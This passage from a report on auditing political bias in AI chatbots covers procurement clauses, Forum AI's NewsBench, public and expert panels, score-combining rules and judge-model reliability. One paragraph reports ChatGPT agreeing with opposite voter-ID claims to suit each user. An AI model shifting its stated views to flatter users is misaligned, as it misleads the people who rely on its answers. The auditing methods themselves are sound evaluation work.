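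Some critics therefore think the government has done too little. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that an earlier OMB memo called for independent evaluation of AI purchases, while M-26-04 mentions none for language models. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and most leading developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that warned OMB about Grok, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. According to Hickok, the administration took no action and kept expanding Grok's use. Even-handed wording won't prevent partisan capture if officials enforce neutrality against only one side's errors.

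The agencies have since had to write the principles into contracts, and their approaches differ. Under the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, a contractor's system must not by default favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must run the bias tests, check compliance every year and correct any bias at its own expense, or the department can withhold payment. The clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes them. It also gives no rule for cases where the two principles conflict, such as when a chatbot tells an employee that burning coal warms the planet, which meets the truth-seeking principle but disfavours a viewpoint.

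The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, first proposed stronger powers and then retreated. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the first draft of its AI clause would have let officials assess contractors' systems for ideological neutrality without notice. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections to a later draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups warned that the government would use its own benchmarks to judge compliance with undefined terms. They feared that an administration could use this power to make developers change their models for political reasons.

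GSA's final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause now requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and no longer bans them from building in partisan judgements. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse, though still some. GSA has yet to complete formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases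 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The Pentagon issued its own templates a day after the clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but that each part of the department may adapt the language. The same chatbot could therefore be held to several versions of the neutrality requirement within one government.

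A government doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can demand information that nobody else can get. But a neutrality test has to include questions about the president, and the president's appointees would score the answers. That conflict of interest exists whichever party is in power. It is less serious when an agency sets terms for a tool its own staff will use than when a government tells the public which chatbots are fair.

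### A panel of experts

Forum AI asks prominent people to define a good answer and then trains judge models to apply their standards. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor and head of news at Meta, founded the company with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on trust and safety at Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reports that the company's network has more than 500 experts. They include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former House speaker, and the journalists Fareed Zakaria and Salena Zito.

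Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company evaluates chatbot answers. Staff first gather topics and questions from online data about what people ask. In long interviews, experts explain how they would critique a chatbot's answer to a hard political question. Staff turn these explanations into a rubric with criteria such as neutrality, evidence, range of sources and how confident the answer sounds. The experts then use the rubric to mark real answers. Where they disagree, staff rewrite the criteria and try again. Once the marks are consistent, the company trains judge models on the experts' marks and reasoning. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to Forum AI's own leadership.

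Because the experts give reasons, this method is easier to criticize than a bare score. But rewriting the criteria until experts agree may leave out disagreements that citizens still have. Forum AI acknowledges that its judge models capture the "central tendency" of expert opinion and that some answers will remain disputed. If seven experts find an answer fair and three find it insulting, a judge model that reproduces the central tendency will pass it.

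Forum AI wants both parties represented but doesn't aim for equal numbers. It argues that insisting on "a perfectly balanced nose count" can work against finding the people it values most, those who can set aside their own views and understand someone else's. It also regards reputation as a safeguard, because its experts have spent decades building public names and would lose more than an anonymous rater by giving in to quiet pressure or accepting a convenient compromise. The company also wants different kinds of expert, because a former policymaker, an investigative reporter and an academic would each notice different faults in an answer about a disputed military strike.

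A good reputation offers some protection against bribery, but less than Forum AI suggests. Arthur Andersen was among the best-known firms in accounting when it helped Waste Management hide its true figures. Reputation offers even less protection against a shared outlook, because experts earn it largely from people like themselves. Summers and McCarthy belong to opposing parties, but both have held high office in Washington, and a voter who distrusts the leaders of both parties may feel that neither represents them. Choosing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans wouldn't fully solve this either, since they could all be insiders. But outsiders could at least check the party balance for themselves, whereas they have to trust that an expert is fair-minded.

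Forum AI's main public test is NewsBench. According to *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. The prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and everyday consumer questions. Judge models assessed the responses for accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources, and agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time.

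| Chatbot | Responses with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 9% | Left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left |

Almost a quarter of all responses failed on neutrality. The ratios in the table show only which way each chatbot's failures leaned. A chatbot with 14 failures, 13 of them to the left, would have the same ratio as one with 1,400 failures, 1,300 to the left.

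The scoring rules had a large effect on the findings. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposite prompts, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, and Forum AI failed it for changing its view to suit the user. An auditor who checked only whether opposite prompts were treated alike might have passed it, because it agreed with both sides equally. Forum AI's best-known figure is that an answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Readers can't tell from that figure how much political slant there was.

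Forum AI also sells its services to AI companies for a monthly fee, and Perplexity's venture fund has invested in it. It both tests chatbots and offers developers data for training chatbots on sensitive topics. A developer could pay Forum AI to teach its chatbot the same standard that Forum AI then uses to judge it, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

### A representative panel of the public

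In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on written principles that it calls a constitution. Participants, chosen to resemble the adult population in characteristics such as age and income, used an online platform called Polis to propose statements about how AI should behave and to vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

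The software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. They merged duplicates, reworded the statements as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on serving people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid. The model trained on the public's version did as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and race. The two models had similar political leanings.

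The experiment showed that ordinary people can write usable rules, but also that organisers still decide a lot, since the researchers chose the sample, moderated the statements and worded the final principles. Because they looked for consensus, the constitution left out statements that divided the two groups, such as those on whether AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. An auditor who chose test questions this way would discard the most contested ones. Consensus is more useful for the scoring rules, because people who disagree about abortion may still agree that a chatbot should describe each side in words its supporters would accept.

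The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from writing rules towards writing tests. Each round of its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, asks roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries what they want from AI. On Weval, a platform it launched in 2025, anyone, including a farmers' association or a church, can write prompts and describe in plain language what a good answer should contain. Judge models then score many chatbots against that description. But the people who choose to write tests aren't a representative sample, and a campaign group could submit dozens of tests.

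Public panels also tend to advise while somebody else decides. In 2025 OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people in several countries to rank chatbot answers and compared their choices with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested, but rejected one that would have allowed more tailored political content, citing the risk of targeted persuasion. OpenAI may well have been right about the risk, but it still made the final decision on a political question.

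### Expertise and democratic authority

Supporters of expert panels think the public doesn't know enough to write or apply a good test. Forum AI argues that the typical rater can't judge whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations presents the strongest competing arguments, or whether an answer about war casualties separates verified facts from the claims of interested parties. These are good examples, but they mostly concern knowledge. A committed opponent of abortion can probably judge better than a former Treasury secretary whether a chatbot answering "Should abortion be legal?" has described the opponents' reasons fairly.

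The philosopher David Estlund objected more generally in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others does not give someone the right to rule them. He called the mistaken inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. The objection has little force against a newspaper that publishes its own chatbot ratings, because readers can ignore them. It has much more force when companies must pass a test to sell to the government or carry an official seal.

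A sample of 1,000 people doesn't automatically have democratic authority either, because people who spend a few minutes voting on statements may never hear the best argument against their view. Ireland used a more demanding method to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2016 and 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a chair spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. The members then voted, and 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

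In the Irish assembly, experts informed the citizens, who then decided. An auditor could divide the work in the same way, with experts correcting false premises and explaining the arguments while the panel chooses the issues and approves the scoring rules. This wouldn't end the dispute, because somebody must still choose the experts, and Irish opponents of abortion complained that the assembly's programme favoured the other side. It would also be slow. Forum AI wants tests that keep up with breaking news, and no assembly could meet for five weekends for every major news event. But a panel could set rules for a year or two and let others write new questions under them.

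### Opponents drafting together

If each side mistrusts the other's choice of experts, the two could write the test together. This is still mostly an idea for AI, but news ratings are a close parallel. AllSides (2025), a company that rates the political slant of American news outlets, uses review panels drawn from across the political spectrum. It also surveys ordinary Americans, who rate an outlet's content without knowing where it came from. The final rating reflects the average view across the spectrum, so it is hard for any one group to control.

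A balanced panel can still apply a crude scoring rule. When AllSides analysed the news app NewsBreak, it gave each article the slant rating of the outlet that published it. Any news story from The Wall Street Journal therefore counted as centrist, even if the story itself leaned left or right.

Members of an AllSides panel judge material together, but some psychologists have gone further and designed tests with their opponents. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people often think it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to disappear when people thought in frequencies, such as how many women out of a hundred fit each description, and Kahneman didn't. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they agreed on a series of experiments, ran them and published the results together in 2001. They still interpreted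 the findings differently, but neither could dismiss the experiments as the other side's work.

An abortion suite could follow the same steps. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion would each propose issues and prompts, and each could challenge the other's as loaded. If they couldn't agree whether to say "fetus" or "unborn child", they could include both versions of the question. They would then agree on the scoring rules and the formula for combining scores, and publish everything before collecting any answers. The losing side couldn't easily call the questions slanted, because it would have helped write and approve them.

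The two sides might also fail to agree on anything. Commissions that draw electoral districts in American states have faced this problem. California's has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs nine votes, including at least three from each of the three groups. Virginia's was split evenly between the two parties and deadlocked in 2021, so the state's Supreme Court had to settle the maps. An auditor who brings opponents together should therefore include people from neither camp and decide beforehand what happens if talks fail.

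The opposite risk is that the two sides agree too easily. Democrats and Republicans might both prefer to leave out questions about the national debt or the influence of party donors. Libertarians, socialists and others who fit neither camp would have no one to object on their behalf. If campaign organisations negotiate for each side, they will know the arguments best, but they also raise money from conflict and may gain more from a public grievance than from a fair test.

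### Rival bodies with rival suites

Several bodies could instead write separate suites without agreeing on anything. This is already happening, and two tests of how chatbots handle foreign propaganda show what it can add. Forum AI found that 15% of responses, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. The public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote prompts based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and avoided repeating falsehoods better than search engines did.

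The NewsBench and NPR results are compatible, because a chatbot can cite Chinese state media in one answer and reject a Chinese falsehood in another. A buyer learns more from seeing both, since someone who saw only the NewsBench results might conclude that chatbots were spreading propaganda, and someone who saw only NPR's might think there was no problem.

Having competing authors write separate tests can also show how much a verdict depends on the test. Grok 4 and the two Claude models scored within two points of one another on Anthropic's test, while NewsBench found that Grok's failures leaned right and Claude's leaned left. This contrast gives readers a reason to ask what each test measured, but it doesn't show that either author was wrong, because the tests covered different model versions and kinds of question.

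Thurnherr and colleagues favour a competitive market for evaluations, partly because a field that relies on a single public body would suffer if that body lost its budget. They suggest public grants to help new organisations enter. Some reformers would go further and have governments license competing verifiers.

Even competing test suites may reflect similar views if most of their funding comes from technology companies or from a few foundations with similar politics. Developers can also advertise whichever score flatters them, and partisans can trust whichever test confirms their suspicions. Competing suites are most useful when the groups that write them test the same chatbots at the same time and publish their questions, so that outsiders can work out why the results differ.

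### Dividing the work

Different parts of the test suite can have different authors. Questions and scoring rules need the consent of people who disagree, so it is best to have opponents and public panels write them. Factual claims need experts. The pass mark depends on what the verdict is for, and an agency buying a chatbot for its own staff has a better claim to set one than an agency rating chatbots for the whole country. Developers can help by pointing out rules that no chatbot could follow, but they shouldn't have the final say on any part of a test of their own products.

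| Part of the suite | Best-suited author | Useful check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A public panel chooses the issues, and opponents word the prompts | Experts look for false premises | Both sides leave out issues that embarrass them |
| Scoring rules | Opponents draft them, and a public panel approves them | Experts advise on facts, and developers on feasibility | The drafters deadlock or ignore smaller groups |
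| Scorers | Members of the public from each camp judge fairness, and experts judge facts | Rival bodies score the same answers again | Everyone doing the scoring shares one outlook |
| Combining the scores | Opponents agree on a formula before anyone collects answers | Rival bodies recalculate with other formulas | One headline figure mixes errors of fact with political slant |
| Pass mark | The buyer sets it for its own purchases, and a public panel for a general seal | Opponents review it before testing begins | A government or developer moves it after seeing the results |

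## Scoring answers when the scorers disagree

Even if opponents agree on the questions and the scoring rules, the people who score a chatbot's answers will often disagree. An auditor has to decide whom to recruit as scorers, whether to hide which company's chatbot wrote each answer, how much of the scoring to give to judge models, and how to turn conflicting scores into a result.

### Combining the scores

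Suppose a panel scores two answers to "Should abortion be legal?" Among left-leaning scorers, 90% approve of answer A and 60% of answer B. Among right-leaning scorers, 30% approve of A and 55% of B.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, panel split evenly | 60 | 57.5 | A |
| Average, panel 70% right-leaning | 48 | 56.5 | B |
| Lower of the two groups' rates | 30 | 55 | B |

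If r is the right-leaning share of the panel, A's average is 90 − 60r and B's is 60 − 5r. The two answers tie when r is 30/55, or about 55%. Whoever recruits the panel could therefore reverse the result by raising the right-leaning share from 50% to 60%, even if each group's ratings stayed the same.

An auditor who averages the panel's scores assumes that approval from one side can offset disapproval from the other, and that the panel has the right mix of the two sides. The auditor could reasonably defend an even split, which gives the sides equal weight, or a panel that mirrors the electorate, which gives each voter equal weight.

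An auditor who scores each answer by the lower of the two groups' approval rates assumes that an answer is only as fair as the less satisfied group finds it. The mix of scorers then doesn't affect the result, as long as each group is large enough to give a reliable figure. Under equal approval, the auditor would pick the answer with the smallest gap between the groups, which here is also B.

One drawback of taking the lower rate is that it ignores how much the other side likes an answer. An answer C with 95% approval on the left and 54% on the right would rank below B, although it gains 35 points on the left and loses only one on the right. Either side can also veto every answer by disapproving of them all, which gives each a score of zero. And because the score depends on one group's figure alone, it is more vulnerable to chance. With 34 scorers in a group, an approval rate of 55% has a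 margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the one-point difference between B and C would be too small to be meaningful.

Auditors can publish both groups' rates whichever rule they use, so that readers can apply a different rule. But if the audit has a pass mark, the auditor has to choose one rule, and should do so before seeing any scores.

### Slant as users perceive it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to score answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and showed Americans the answers in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 per person.

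*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The average scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Members of both parties rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning.

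The researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok, xAI's chatbot, now scored as the most left-leaning of the major models, and that Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five shown. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores don't describe today's chatbots, but newspapers have reused the questions in their own tests.

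Republicans and Democrats both thought the answers leaned toward Democrats, which is the best reason to think they really did. Partisans often see even-handed coverage as hostile, so complaints from Republicans alone would have proved little. But that tendency wouldn't lead Democrats to say that answers leaned their own way. Hiding the models' names also stopped people from judging Grok by their opinion of Musk.

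Readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions that depend mainly on values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Hall accepts that false answers can seem neutral and true ones can seem partisan, and suspects that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might itself seem biased.

Scorers also can't notice that an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. One model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and scorers placed its answer on the left. Most Americans know those arguments, but a one-sided answer on an obscure point of trade law might have seemed complete. The scorers' idea of the centre is also American, and the death penalty answer would look much less left-wing in western Europe, where no EU country has the death penalty.

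Perceived slant is therefore strong evidence of how the American public will receive a chatbot and reasonable evidence that its answers favour one side's values, but poor evidence of whether those answers are accurate or what the developer intended.

Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. This is hard to interpret on its own, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The researchers' experiment is more convincing. Harrison reports that when they told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less bias in the new answers and thought they were better.

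### Mixed panels and blind surveys at AllSides

With its blind surveys and mixed review panels, AllSides has more practice than most organisations at scoring political content with people who disagree.

For the survey in AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), staff collected ten headlines and stories from each of five outlets and removed anything that identified the source. Of the 438 participants, 177 described their bias as left or lean left, 102 as centre, and 159 as right or lean right. They rated the material on a five-point scale. AllSides converted the ratings to numbers from −9 (left) to +9 (right) and averaged them for each group and for everyone together. People can sign up for these surveys, so the participants may follow the news more closely than most people do.

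The groups mostly agreed on which way each outlet leaned but disagreed on how far. Every group placed MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) on the left. Scorers who described their own bias as left put Newsweek in the centre, while every other group, including those who only leaned left, thought it leaned left. Scorers on the right thought The Daily Wire only leaned right, while everyone else put it firmly on the right.

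Small differences of this kind can decide a rating. In December 2024 The Washington Post averaged −1.01, and AllSides rated it Lean Left, a category that begins at −1.00. Only the scorers on the left had placed the paper in the centre, so a few more of them could have changed its rating.

In a traditional AllSides editorial review, each panellist chooses a number from −6 to +6, and staff calculate a weighted average. Panellists may discuss the evidence, but they can override the calculated rating only if everyone present agrees on a new number. AllSides (2026) has since added a quicker method in which six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, separately score 15 headlines and seven full articles. They see the articles in their original format, so this review isn't blind.

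Separate scoring keeps one confident panellist from swaying the rest. Ad Fontes Media, a rival company, instead has three analysts, one each from the left, right and centre, score an article, then compare scores and try to settle their differences. If large gaps remain, a second balanced panel scores the article again. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also hide a disagreement that readers would want to know about. An auditor could get the benefits of both methods by publishing each person's score from before the discussion alongside the final one.

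When AllSides' blind survey and its panel disagree, the panel's rating can prevail. In 2022 blind scorers thought Forbes leaned left, but AllSides kept it at Center after an editorial review, noting that reviewers see more of an outlet's content. AllSides' *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey White Paper* (2023) describes a similar case, in which the public placed One America News at Lean Right and a small panel left it at Right. Seeing more content is a good reason to trust the reviewers, but they also knew which outlet they were judging.

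The left-right scale itself causes problems. AllSides' first six-person review moved The Bulwark, which anti-Trump conservatives founded, from Lean Right to Left. All six reviewers placed it somewhere on the left, so one side's prejudice doesn't explain the result. But all three articles AllSides cited as examples criticised Trump or his policies, and the scale has no separate place for conservatives who oppose a Republican president. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) that the system is "too confined to the left/right binary". Chatbot auditors who sort their scorers into two camps will have the same problem.

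Joan Donovan, who teaches journalism at Boston University, told CJR that some bias raters are acting as "a referee in a game that has very few rules". AllSides also earns money from companies whose work it rates, including Newsweek. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, reported the objection that bias charts leave out the quality of the reporting, although two of the experts it consulted praised AllSides' stated methods. An outlet or a chatbot can be politically centrist and still get its facts wrong, so a slant score should be paired with a separate accuracy score.

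### How well judge models agree with people

Human panels are slow and costly. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his were too expensive to run regularly, and Forum AI's NewsBench alone produced more than 12,000 responses to score. Most large tests therefore use AI models as judges, and the auditor has to show that the models score responses as people would.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which the judge model and the human scorers give the same mark. It can flatter a judge. If people pass 95% of answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

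κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each scorer uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three general benchmarks. On one that records which of two answers people prefer, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes.

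Forum AI has a widely repeated figure of its own. Its founder, Campbell Brown, told TechCrunch in May 2026 that the company wants its judge models to match expert consensus about 90% of the time and has reached that level, according to AI Directory. (NewsBench reported 86%.) This suggests that the judges usually reproduce the verdicts on which the company's experts settle, which is useful when there are thousands of answers to score. How useful depends on how many answers fail. Consider two imaginary sets of 1,000 answers:

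| | Failures common | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the experts fail | 250 | 50 |
| Answers the judge fails | 250 | 50 |
| Answers both fail | 200 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | −0.05 |

The judge can agree with the experts on 90% of answers in both sets, even if it finds 80% of the answers that the experts fail in the set where failures are common and none of them in the other set.

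Kappa has a weakness too, since it can drop sharply when one mark is much more common than the other, even if the scorers agree on nearly everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason and reports alternatives, including PABAK, which for two possible marks equals 2pₒ − 1. But PABAK would be 0.80 for both sets in the table, so it would not show that one judge caught nothing. Publishing the counts themselves is safer.

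Auditors should also publish those counts separately for left-leaning and right-leaning answers. A judge that disagrees with the experts on 100 answers in 1,000 has 90% raw agreement, however the errors are distributed. Errors spread evenly across left-leaning and right-leaning answers may do little harm to a comparison between chatbots, but the judge is badly biased if all 100 are answers it passed and the experts failed for leaning left. A judge that agrees with experts may also still disagree with the public. Hall found that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

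*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared judge models' ratings of political slant with people's. Three judge models and three volunteers from the researchers' lab scored 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.626, so one accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The test was hard because the researchers chose the kind of answers on which the judges disagreed most. However, three volunteers from one lab also represent the public poorly.

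A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. If an auditor always showed the essay in favour of legal abortion before the essay against it, this position bias would look like political bias. An auditor can avoid this by showing every pair in both orders. A judge that does well at one task can also do badly at another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges at predicting people's preferences but twentieth on a benchmark of objective correctness, so an auditor needs to test a judge on political answers before using it to score them.

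An auditor can correct a judge's errors by having people score a sample, measuring how far the judge departs from them, and adjusting the remaining scores. This can mislead if the judge's error differs between chatbots. Suppose the judge passes 80% of chatbot X's answers and 76% of chatbot Y's, but X's style inflates its rate by ten points while Y's rate is accurate. The true rates are then 70% and 76%. An auditor who measures the error on X alone and subtracts ten points from both will report 70% and 66%, wrongly ranking X above Y. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that shared corrections can reverse a comparison in this way while making the result look highly certain. The human-scored sample therefore has to include answers from every chatbot in the test.

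### When the judge shares the chatbot's blind spots

According to research summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judge models tend to give higher marks to models from their own family. AISI adds that they can also favour longer answers, particular styles or certain keywords. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in their 21 models, so that bias may be fading, but they didn't test whether judges favour their own family. Removing the chatbot's name won't necessarily prevent family bias, because the style of the answer remains.

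Hall's main objection to the political tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 is that both used the companies' own models as judges. A model that picked up a political slant in training may be unable to detect that slant in its own answers. *Poli-Bias* shows some ways to reduce the problem. It used a Claude model as its main judge and tested no other Anthropic model. It then had a model from another developer score everything again, hid the names of the countries in the scenarios, and compared the judge's marks with people's. The ranking of the chatbots held up.

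Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In this formula, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise that figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge matched or outperformed the whole panel. Human panels were worth roughly four to six independent votes by the same measure.

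*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, in which ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Neither study was about politics, and an "error" on a contested value question can only mean a departure from what some group of people thinks. But if models share mistakes about plain sentences, they could easily share a view of which words sound neutral.

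Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to an AI system and its AI auditor. Suppose a chatbot uses a phrase that opponents of abortion find insulting. The chatbot has missed a fault, and the auditor's judge model may miss it too. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that each misses a given fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

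Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose the chatbot and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that both miss is 1% if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 10% if ρ = 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's finding that nine judges are worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.4375. The share that both miss is then 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or 4.94%. Out of 1,000 faults, the chatbot misses 100. An auditor with unrelated misses would miss about 10 of these, and the correlated one about 49.

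Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when an auditor uses the chatbot's own model family, 90% of its misses share a cause with the chatbot's. That auditor would catch only 9.9% of the faults the chatbot missed, while one using another company's model would catch 50.9%. Adding more judges from the same family wouldn't help much, since they would all tend to miss the same things.

The researchers conclude that an auditor's independence should be graded, not just judged yes or no. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on three matters: who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The lowest score is the overall grade. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get 0 if it ran the developer's model on the developer's unverified reports. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the score for shared technology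 can't exceed 1.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that uses the developer's model family finds and reports as few as 8.9% of missed faults, while the developer's own staff find and report at least 51.6% with an unrelated model and tamper-proof records. These percentages depend on inputs that were chosen rather than measured, including the assumption that an internal team would report 60% of the faults it caught. Staff might be much less willing to report that their employer's chatbot insults half the country. The formula is more useful than the percentages, and it also applies to people, since two human scorers from the same social circle may overlook the same insult.

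An auditor should therefore choose judge models from outside the families under test, name them in the report, and have people from each political camp score some of the answers. Forum AI sends its hardest cases to a bipartisan panel, and many auditors would naturally start with the cases on which the judge models disagree. The human scorers also need a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because in Kohli's main test the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and contradicted the human majority on about 9% of those.

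## Checking whether another test would reverse the verdict

Even a well-chosen panel of scorers can judge only the answers the auditor collected. Another auditor who asked about different subjects or allowed longer answers might reach the opposite verdict on the same chatbot. Five recent tests of political bias illustrate how far results can diverge.

Developers ran two of the tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of the company's own models, with questions that range from neutral to angry. Anthropic's test is the one that uses paired requests. In October 2026 the company reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, checked five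 Anthropic pages and did not find the number of pairs, the scorer or the margin of error for that figure.

Outsiders ran the other three tests. In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post asked the models behind several chatbots questions designed by researchers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, an automated summary, give results for individual models. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts about policy proposals before Sweden's September election. Two Wallenberg research funders supported the study, according to Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots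 stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Convovo, a research and design studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, made two models choose candidates in the US midterms. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report on that test.

| Test | Author and funder | Task and number of items | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each worded five ways | GPT-5 thinking, on five kinds of bias | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than older models |
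| Anthropic, November 2025 and October 2026 | Anthropic | 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Claude models 94–95% even-handed in 2025, 99% in 2026 |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | The newspaper | Researchers' political questions, with answers of at most 30 words | Each answer classed as left only, right only or both | Left only: GPT-5.5 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides over 90% of the time |
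| Chalmers, September 2026 | Academics at Chalmers and elsewhere, with Wallenberg funding | 148,302 texts: 107 proposals × 77 writing tasks × 3 framings × 6 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear preference for a party. Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender |
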